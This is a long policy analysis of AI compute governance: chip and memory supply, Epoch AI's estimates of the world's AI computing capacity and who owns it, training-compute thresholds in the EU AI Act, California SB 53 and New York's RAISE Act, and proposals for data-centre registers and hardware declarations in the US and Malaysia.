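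TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October he could no longer tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan to follow in early 2028.

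Packaging still limits how many chips some companies can produce. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million because Google had too little CoWoS packaging capacity.

### What 10 GW would take

At the GB200's power draw, 10 GW of IT power supports about 4.8 million chips, equivalent to 12 million H100s. NVIDIA had shipped only about 3 million chips of that generation, Blackwell, by October 2025, roughly a year after sales began.

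The five largest designers produced about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. At that rate, a 10 GW order of 12 million H100e would take eight months of the world's output. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, the year's output would be about 33 million H100e, and the order would take a little over a third of it.

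The same order would take a similar share of the memory. Ten gigawatts of GB300s contains 4.1 million chips with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, or 1.2 billion gigabytes in total. Micron valued the whole HBM market at $35 billion in 2025. At the usual price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, $35 billion buys 1.8 to 3.5 billion gigabytes, so the order would have used between a third and two thirds of that year's supply.

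At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW would cost $380 billion, with $260 billion going to servers and networks and $120 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every chip because that cost has barely changed between generations.

Rack prices give a similar result. SemiAnalysis puts a 72-GPU rack of GB200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. A gigawatt needs about 6,650 of these racks, which would cost $21 billion to $23 billion. That would leave $3 billion to $5 billion of Epoch AI's $26 billion figure for the network between racks.

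Broadcom closed $35 billion of financing in June for a 1 GW deployment for Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If that pays only for servers and networks, it is a third more than Epoch AI's estimate of their cost. More expensive memory could explain part of the difference, since high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already made up about two thirds of the component cost of leading chips at the end of 2025.

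### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip designers rarely publish how many chips they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue:

Chips sold = revenue from AI computing × one chip's share of it ÷ average price

NVIDIA reports its revenue from computing products every quarter, and its executives' remarks to investors indicate how that revenue is split among chip generations. Dividing a generation's revenue by the price per chip gives an estimate of how many were sold. The estimate depends heavily on the price, which comes from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

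NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors partly cancel, so the combined estimate is only about 2% too low, but the Blackwell estimate is 15% too low.

Less evidence is available for the other chip designers. The table shows the basis of each estimate beside Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025.

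| Designer | Output, H100e | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2.96 million | 66% | Reported revenue, checked against disclosed totals |
| Google | 0.98 million | 22% | Broadcom's revenue, and a price built up from component costs |
| AMD | 0.23 million | 5% | Reported revenue and estimated prices |
| Amazon | 0.22 million | 5% | One disclosure, known large sites and a few analysts |
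| Huawei | 0.13 million | 3% | Analysts' estimates of volume |

Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon figures.

Component supply provides another check on the count of chips sold in 2025. If those chips would have needed more memory or packaging than factories made, the count is too high. Epoch AI puts the probability of such a shortfall at about 5% for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and close to zero for CoWoS packaging.

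Components that the count doesn't account for can also be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four large American designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it before new export controls, and Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China that December.

### The world total and its owners

Epoch AI published its first total for the world's AI computing capacity on 8 January 2026. It counted over 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which would draw over 10 GW (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026)). The power figure covers only the chips, not overheads such as cooling.

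By May, the estimate for chips sold up to the end of 2025 was roughly 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)).

If the 2.5-fold growth rate continued for three more quarters, about 42 million H100e would have been sold by the end of September 2026, and about 33 million would be running. Only one designer has a recent figure, and it is close to the trend. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compared with 1.9 million on the trend. Growth was faster in 2023, when quarterly sales of computing capacity rose about sixfold in a year.

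Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI). Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips, and only xAI owned most of what it used. Customs records and production data suggest that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

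### What the count is worth to a government

A world total is needed to work out what share of the world's AI computing the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database hold. Dividing the capacity of those sites by the total gives the 46% coverage quoted earlier. If 33 million H100e are running worldwide, about 18 million are outside these sites, enough for fifteen sites like the single campus. But coverage could be anywhere from 30 to 79%, so the missing amount could be anywhere from 7 million to 23 million.

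A count this rough can't detect any of the test cases. The single campus holds 1.2 million H100e, as do the forty scattered sites combined, in each case under 4% of what is running. The foreign rental holds 12,000, or about 0.04%. Ownership figures don't reveal the rental either, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so the Chinese tenant would not appear.

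A government could get a much better total by asking TSMC how many AI chips it packages and the designers how many they ship. Both have exact figures. But it would still not know where the chips are, and several other things would be missing:

- **Resale.** A chip enters the count through its designer's revenue, so a later sale to someone else leaves no trace.
- **Storage.** NVIDIA may record revenue when it delivers to a server builder, months before the chip runs. Unsold stock isn't counted at all.
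- **Retirement.** Epoch AI doesn't subtract scrapped chips. This matters little so far, because its quarterly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025.
- **Small makers.** Several companies with modest sales are left out.

### China's own output

Huawei produced 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about three times its estimated output in a typical quarter of 2024. Even at that higher quarterly output, it would need more than two years to fill the single campus.

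Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production are weak. Epoch AI lists exactly 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 12,500 of the newer 910C for each of the first three quarters of 2024, which looks like an annual estimate divided evenly. It warns readers not to take the error ranges literally. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that Huawei will produce about 2% as much AI computing as NVIDIA over 2025 to 2027. Voronoi's figures give 4.5% for the end of 2025. Both could be right if NVIDIA grows faster than Huawei, as it may with its Rubin chips.

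Part of China's output relies on foreign components. Some Ascend chips contain dies that TSMC made and intermediaries diverted to Huawei, and others use stockpiled Samsung memory. Huawei's future output therefore depends partly on how long those stocks last and how quickly Chinese manufacturers learn to make HBM, which they find difficult.

Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as China's main source of new AI computing, at least by rated speed (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*). Chinese companies held computing power equivalent to about 1.16 million NVIDIA H100 chips at the end of 2025 (chipbriefing's *Weekly*), or about 6% of the world total. Smuggled chips would add another 660,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate, bringing the share to about 9%.

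### Power, chips or money

China has power available for AI but lacks the chips to use it. Elsewhere, it is less clear whether power or chips will limit growth first. AI companies complained mostly about power in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. CNAS argues that chips became the tighter limit in 2026. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again.

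Prices are better evidence than executives' remarks. Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. That shows computing is scarce, but a shortage of powered buildings would also raise chip rental prices.

Memory prices help show whether power or chip supply is the tighter limit. If power were tighter, companies would order fewer chips than factories could make, and memory makers would have to compete for customers. But SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects the power capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while the DRAM available to buyers grows by only about a quarter.

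Power is more likely to be the limit later in the decade. If 2026's chips were all GB200s, they would need about 27 GW of IT power, plus cooling. The IEA's forecast of 90 GW of new AI capacity by the end of the decade averages only about 22 GW a year. If chip production keeps growing, either companies will build data centers faster than the IEA expects or chips will sit unused in warehouses. Unused chips are a real possibility because gas turbine makers have sold most of their output into the 2030s.

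Money could run short sooner. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. The leading developers have quadrupled their computing each year partly by taking a larger share of the total. Once they can't take much more, keeping up that pace would require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

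SK Hynix expects cloud companies' investment to grow by just over 60% in 2027. With chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, the companies would buy roughly twice as much computing in 2027 as in 2026, so growth would already be slower than the recent 2.5-fold rate.

Investors are still willing to fund very large plans. Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, that would cost about $760 billion, over twenty times the first $35 billion. Chip output would also have to grow. Broadcom expects Anthropic to need 10 GW in 2028, and Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports expected demand of more than 5 GW from OpenAI on top of that. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 were enough for only about 6 GW a year.

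On balance, chips are the most likely limit through 2027, and memory is the component in shortest supply. After that, power and money both look more likely than chips to be the limit, though SK Hynix's forecast of a chip shortage through 2030 is evidence against this.

A shortage of any one input leaves the others idle, but idle chips cost more than an idle building. An empty building with power ties up $12 billion per gigawatt, while chips without power tie up $26 billion per gigawatt and lose value quickly as better ones appear. Companies therefore have good reason to secure more power than they have chips for, which makes announced gigawatts a poor guide to how much computing will arrive.

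A shortage of one input can also cause a shortage of another. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. Similarly, memory makers were losing money in 2023 and cut investment that year and the next, which is partly why they can't meet demand now. If AI companies struggled to raise funds in 2027, chipmakers might delay new factories again, and chips could still be scarce in 2030 even after funding recovered.

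## Thresholds on training compute

Counts of chips and gigawatts show how much computing power exists, but not which models are trained with it. A training-compute threshold applies to individual models. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations, its developer has extra legal duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan.

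Thresholds on training compute are meant to identify, with little effort, which models deserve scrutiny. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skilled people and access to the model, while comparing its training compute with a threshold takes neither. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and that frontier runs are so expensive that a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

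Training compute predicts a model's abilities only roughly, so a threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Those errors are tolerable when the threshold serves as a filter, but would not be if it were a ban. A model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.

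### The European Union's 10²⁵ presumption

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission uses a threshold of 10²³ training operations to help identify them. Providers must document their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Article 51(2) of the Act sets a higher threshold. A general-purpose model is "presumed to have high-impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act classifies a model that has them as having systemic risk. The model's provider must test it (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents,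 and protect the weights and hardware. These duties apply even if the provider releases the weights openly.

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission reasons in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so providers should estimate total training compute before the main run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of a large model months before its release. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

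A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot cite safety measures in support, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than proving there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

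The guidelines count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards 10²⁵ | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main run) and fine-tuning | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
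| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training separate models that score this one's answers |
| Any other computing that directly adjusts the weights | Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Providers may calculate the total from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak rate and U the utilisation. The figure of 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations for 90 days on the single campus comes from the same calculation. Alternatively, they can calculate it from the model:

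C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The formula works for "dense" language models, which use every weight for every token. A dense model with 100 billion weights would pass 10²⁵ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a provider that honestly estimates 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 10²⁵. This matters little because the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, which adds 30% in two months.

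These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It asked some developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, and also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

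In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. The training-compute threshold for general-purpose models is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for these models continue as planned, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) treats the power to fine their providers as in force since August.

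### The 10²⁶ line in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a separate threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold for models.

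*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer, and counts as "large" if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

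Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

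The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Large developers there must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The information on California's penalties comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

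| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Extra test for the fullest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Notice of a coming model | Within two weeks of knowing it will pass the line | None | None for each model, but the developer must have a current statement on file |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
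| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status | Fines possible since August 2026 | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Neither state requires developers to disclose how many operations they used. Each developer determines privately whether it is above the threshold, and the state sees only the documents that result. Of these duties, only the EU's notice gives a government a figure for training compute.

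It is harder to tell whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models never released to the public. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, concludes that internal research models generally fall outside it. They can both be right about different models, because the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes code for a company's product might qualify, while one that only runs experiments might not. California's rules are clearer, since a developer has duties once it starts training and must report on internal use.

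### From operations to hours and megawatts

At 30% utilisation, the 1 GW example performs 7.2 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. Dividing a threshold by that rate gives the time a run takes to reach it. The last row of the table gives a rough rental cost for the computing, based on Thomas's revenue figure of $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt per year.

| | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
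|---|---|---|
| Time on a 1 GW site | 3.9 hours | 39 hours |
| Time on a 10 GW site | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| IT power needed for a 90-day run | 1.8 MW | 18 MW |
| GB200 racks needed for a 90-day run | 12 | 119 |
| Approximate rental cost | $4 million to $5 million | $44 million to $53 million |

Compute thresholds still cover the largest models as sites reach gigawatt scale. Grok 4 used 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one, and a 90-day run on the single campus would use 560 and 56 times as much as those thresholds. As the industry grows, more models cross the thresholds, because a run that once required one of the world's largest clusters now needs only a small part of an ordinary data centre. A well-funded start-up can afford to train a model at the EU threshold, which costs about $5 million. The argument that thresholds spare small companies is therefore stronger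 for the American threshold of 10²⁶ than for the EU's 10²⁵.

Number formats also affect these times. The Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 16-bit or 4-bit numbers, and the state laws make no distinction either. A gigawatt of H100s working at 16 bits would take about 13 hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, and a gigawatt of Rubin chips working at 4 bits would take 40 minutes. A developer that switches to shorter numbers could cross a threshold with a model no more capable than one just below it.

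### How many models are above the lines

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the coming months. Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September that hundreds would do so in the next few years.

Current counts are poor because many developers do not publish their training compute. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand report of Epoch AI's figures, says that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP had more than doubled to over 30 by May 2026. Some of the increase may come from new estimates for old models. The count fits Bertuzzi's forecast of tens, but it is too early to test the forecast of hundreds.

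The available hardware could train hundreds of large models a year. If 33 million H100e are running worldwide at 30% utilisation, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ operations a year. One percent of that would train around 620 models at 10²⁵ operations each, or 62 at 10²⁶. The number of companies that want their own large model limits the total more than the supply of computing does.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP should then trail the number above 10²⁵ by roughly that long, passing 30 around October 2027, if smaller developers keep pace with the frontier. If they fall behind, it would happen later.

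More models above the threshold mean more work for regulators. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), roughly one for each model in the May count. With 300 models, each person would have about eight, and the unit would need another way to choose which ones to examine.

### Cheaper training and smaller models

Critics object that a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in between seven months and just over two years. Models trained just below the threshold therefore become more capable every year. The largest training runs are also growing, so the threshold falls further behind the frontier.

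Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, regardless of what those models can do, which is a reason to raise the threshold. SB 53 is meant to prevent deaths and damage, and a model that can help someone build a weapon is no safer because a larger one exists, so on that basis the threshold should fall. But SB 53 also provides for a yearly review to keep its definition at the frontier. California's legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

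Supporters of compute thresholds argue that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so scrutinising those models gives developers and governments time to prepare defences before models trained with less compute gain the same abilities. This is a good argument for examining the first model with a new ability, but thresholds do little about later models with that ability, which may fall well below every threshold.

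Another objection is that much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning and from longer computation when it answers. Reinforcement learning is the smaller problem, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly count it and the Commission's general rule covers it too. Computation used to answer questions does not count toward the thresholds. Even a model that worked 10,000 times as long on a hard problem as on a typical chatbot answer would use only about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold. A regulator testing a model above the threshold can allow for this by letting it compute for a long time, but the threshold does not prompt any test of a model below it.

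Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, is a bigger gap, though the European rules narrow it. Suppose a small model with 20 billion weights trains on 10 trillion tokens written by a dense model with a trillion weights. By the formula above, training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁵, because a model uses roughly a third as many operations to produce a token as to train on one. The Commission counts those operations toward the small model's total, which puts it above the threshold, unless the tokens are publicly accessible. The compute used to train the large model doesn't count in either case.

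The Commission treats a company that adapts someone else's model as the new provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, a third is 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Another company could therefore use 10²⁶ operations to improve it, ten times the EU's own threshold, without taking on a provider's duties. This exemption is generous, and it will grow as the original models use more training compute.

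### Totals that developers report themselves

A threshold also depends on developers reporting their training compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU Act nor the former American order provided an independent technical way to check the reported totals or to show that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Developers can also divide training among computing providers so that no one outside the company sees all of it.

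A large lie about training compute is harder to hide than a small one. Nobody outside the company could easily tell 9 × 10²⁴ operations from 1.1 × 10²⁵, but a model so close to the threshold is not the one regulators most need to find. A developer hiding a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations would have to explain what a gigawatt of chips had been doing for three months. The false figure would conflict with the company's accounts and with what staff and suppliers knew, and power records could provide an outside check.

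The Commission can also demand documents, fine providers for incorrect or misleading answers and evaluate a model itself. The American states have less information because they don't ask for total training compute. California must at least consider in its annual review whether outsiders could verify its definitions. Self-reporting is probably good enough to identify large, well-known developers that want to sell in these markets, but it is much less effective at detecting a developer that trains in secret.

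### Other ways to choose what to examine

Erben and colleagues, in a study cited by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, propose raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and recommend regular reviews. Raising it would be simple, but if training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth would offset the increase in about 17 months. The Commission can already change the threshold and must do so when technology requires it, but it has no formula or timetable.

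A threshold that moves with the frontier would last longer. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run were about 5.6 × 10²⁷ at the start of 2027, the threshold would be 5.6 × 10²⁶, just above Grok 4's training compute. A year later it would be 2.8 × 10²⁷. The regulator's workload would stay fairly steady as long as the number of companies near the frontier did. But one company's secret run could change its competitors' duties, and a model with dangerous abilities would drop out of scope merely because newer models used more compute.

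A regulator could avoid the first problem by updating the number every year. California has a suitable procedure, since its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after that. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York originally planned to identify large developers by a threshold of $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models. By the rental estimate above, $100 million would pay for about two training runs of 10²⁶ operations. That version also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue test. Revenue is easier to check, but a company with billions from investors and nothing to sell yet would avoid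 the most extensive duties.

Counting all the computing a company uses would answer several of the objections. The single campus, running for a year at 30% utilisation, would perform 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations, and all of them would count, whether they went into one huge model, a hundred small ones, reinforcement learning or inference. Judging by Anthropic's filing, such a threshold would be easy to apply to the leading companies, because a company that spends $8.95 billion on computing in six months is clearly above any sensible limit. But a company total would not identify which model to test. It would also cover cloud companies that only run other people's models, unless the law assigned the operations to their customers.

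Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about more directly than any count of operations does. Britain relies on these tests, which its AI Security Institute runs before models are released, by agreement with the developers. But only an existing model can be tested, so tests can't give notice of a training run before it starts. Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. Somebody still has to decide which models to test, and a compute threshold is an easy way to do that.

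The most workable arrangement would probably combine a company-wide threshold to identify developers, an annually updated per-model threshold to trigger tests, and a power to designate individual models in exceptional cases. The EU already has the designation power and a per-model threshold, but the threshold has not changed since lawmakers set it.

### The three test cases

| | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
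|---|---|---|
| Single campus | 3.9 hours | 39 hours |
| Forty scattered sites, linked | 3.9 hours | 39 hours |
| One scattered site alone | 6.4 days | 64 days |
| Foreign rental | 16 days | 161 days |

Almost any serious training run on the single campus would pass both thresholds within its first two days. If the company planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the EU before training began, even though the campus is in the United States. The notice would include the expected number of operations but would not have to include where they take place.

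Spreading the run over forty sites makes no legal difference, because the developer counts operations per model, not per building. This is an advantage over the grid rules, most of which start at 50 MW or more and so miss a 35 MW site. But the evidence is weaker, because each landlord would see only a fortieth of the work and only the developer could easily add it up.

In 90 days the foreign rental could perform 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold but below the American ones. If the Chinese tenant offered the resulting model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission, like any other provider, and appoint a representative there. If it used the model only in China, it would have no obligations to any of these governments, and the country hosting the chips would not learn from the threshold who was using them.

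## Registers of data centres and duties to report

Training-compute thresholds apply to a model and depend on its developer to do the counting. Governments can also start from the building and require whoever runs a data centre to report it. People call this registration, but the word covers three different duties:

- A site list records where data centres are and who owns them.
- An energy report gives a site's electricity use, usually once a year, and often its water use as well.
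- A hardware declaration gives the number and type of chips at a site and, in its fullest form, who uses them.

A hardware declaration is the most useful of these for AI governance because chip counts convert directly into operations per second. Energy figures don't convert directly because a gigawatt can support 0.69 million or 3.5 million H100e, depending on the chip. Most existing schemes are still energy reports, since lawmakers wrote them to address electricity bills, water and emissions. Site lists mostly come from grid regulation. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that FERC has approved a list that utilities will fill in with their customers of 50 MW or more.

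### Hardware declarations

The United States came close to requiring hardware declarations in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. A company would have had to notify BIS if it acquired, developed or came to possess a large computing cluster, or planned to within six months. The cluster had to meet two conditions:

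- Its machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s".
- Its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was above 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity.

"Transitively connected" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even through other machines. Under a note in the rule, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Chipmakers count the same way, so a company could use a chip's published dense speed.

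However, the rule did not specify a number format. At 8 bits, 20,000 GB200 chips reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second and need about 42 MW of IT power. The threshold corresponds to 84 MW at 16 bits and 21 MW at 4 bits. The phrase "for AI training" suggests the format a company uses for training, now mostly 8 bits, but a company near the threshold could have disputed which format applied.

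Companies would have sent BIS notices four times a year, then had 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. The order called for each cluster's location and total computing power, but the question topics listed in the draft mostly concerned models, such as training plans, ownership of weights and safety tests. BIS could also have asked about chips and tenants, but the draft did not require it to. BIS would have kept the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act.

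BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. The chips now running worldwide could fill about 650 clusters at the 10²⁰ threshold, so the same rule would cover many more companies today. The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked the order on which it was based.

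Malaysia is planning a hardware declaration for a different reason: it wants to show that restricted American chips stay in the country. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)). On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said companies would have to disclose their sites' operators and locations and the number of GPUs they bring in (Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). They would also have to disclose electricity use and the names of hyperscale customers, the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

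The declaration will cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A site full of Huawei chips could therefore omit them from its declaration. Operators had also given the ministry no details about their customers in China, because they had not previously been required to and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators may not have these details themselves. In a colocation site, the operator provides the building and power, while customers bring their own equipment and may have customers of their own.

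Import counts also don't show whether chips have since left the country. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysia, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. The government hopes that power use will expose such cases, but Tom's Hardware points out that chips differ in their rated power and rarely draw exactly that amount. Ten megawatts of IT power could supply 4,800 GB200s or 6,900 H100s. Malaysian data centres also use only about half of their declared capacity, according to EdgeProp, so a half-empty hall would not stand out, and inspectors would have to count the chips on site.

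### Energy reports

The American government does not yet measure how much electricity data centres use. Surveys of utilities' sales usually divide customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 large sites used 82 TWh a year, but the researchers had to assume how much of its capacity each site used. They put Virginia's sites at 15.5% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, estimates that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages cover different areas and years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the study missed a great deal of data centres' electricity use.

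ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), which argues for more transparency, compares the lack of information about data centres with the energy shortages of the 1970s, when Congress set up the office that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. The EIA began voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked about energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling (EIA (2026)). Each company had to describe only one of its data centres, so it could choose an unrepresentative one. In April, the agency told two senators that it planned a mandatory national survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)).

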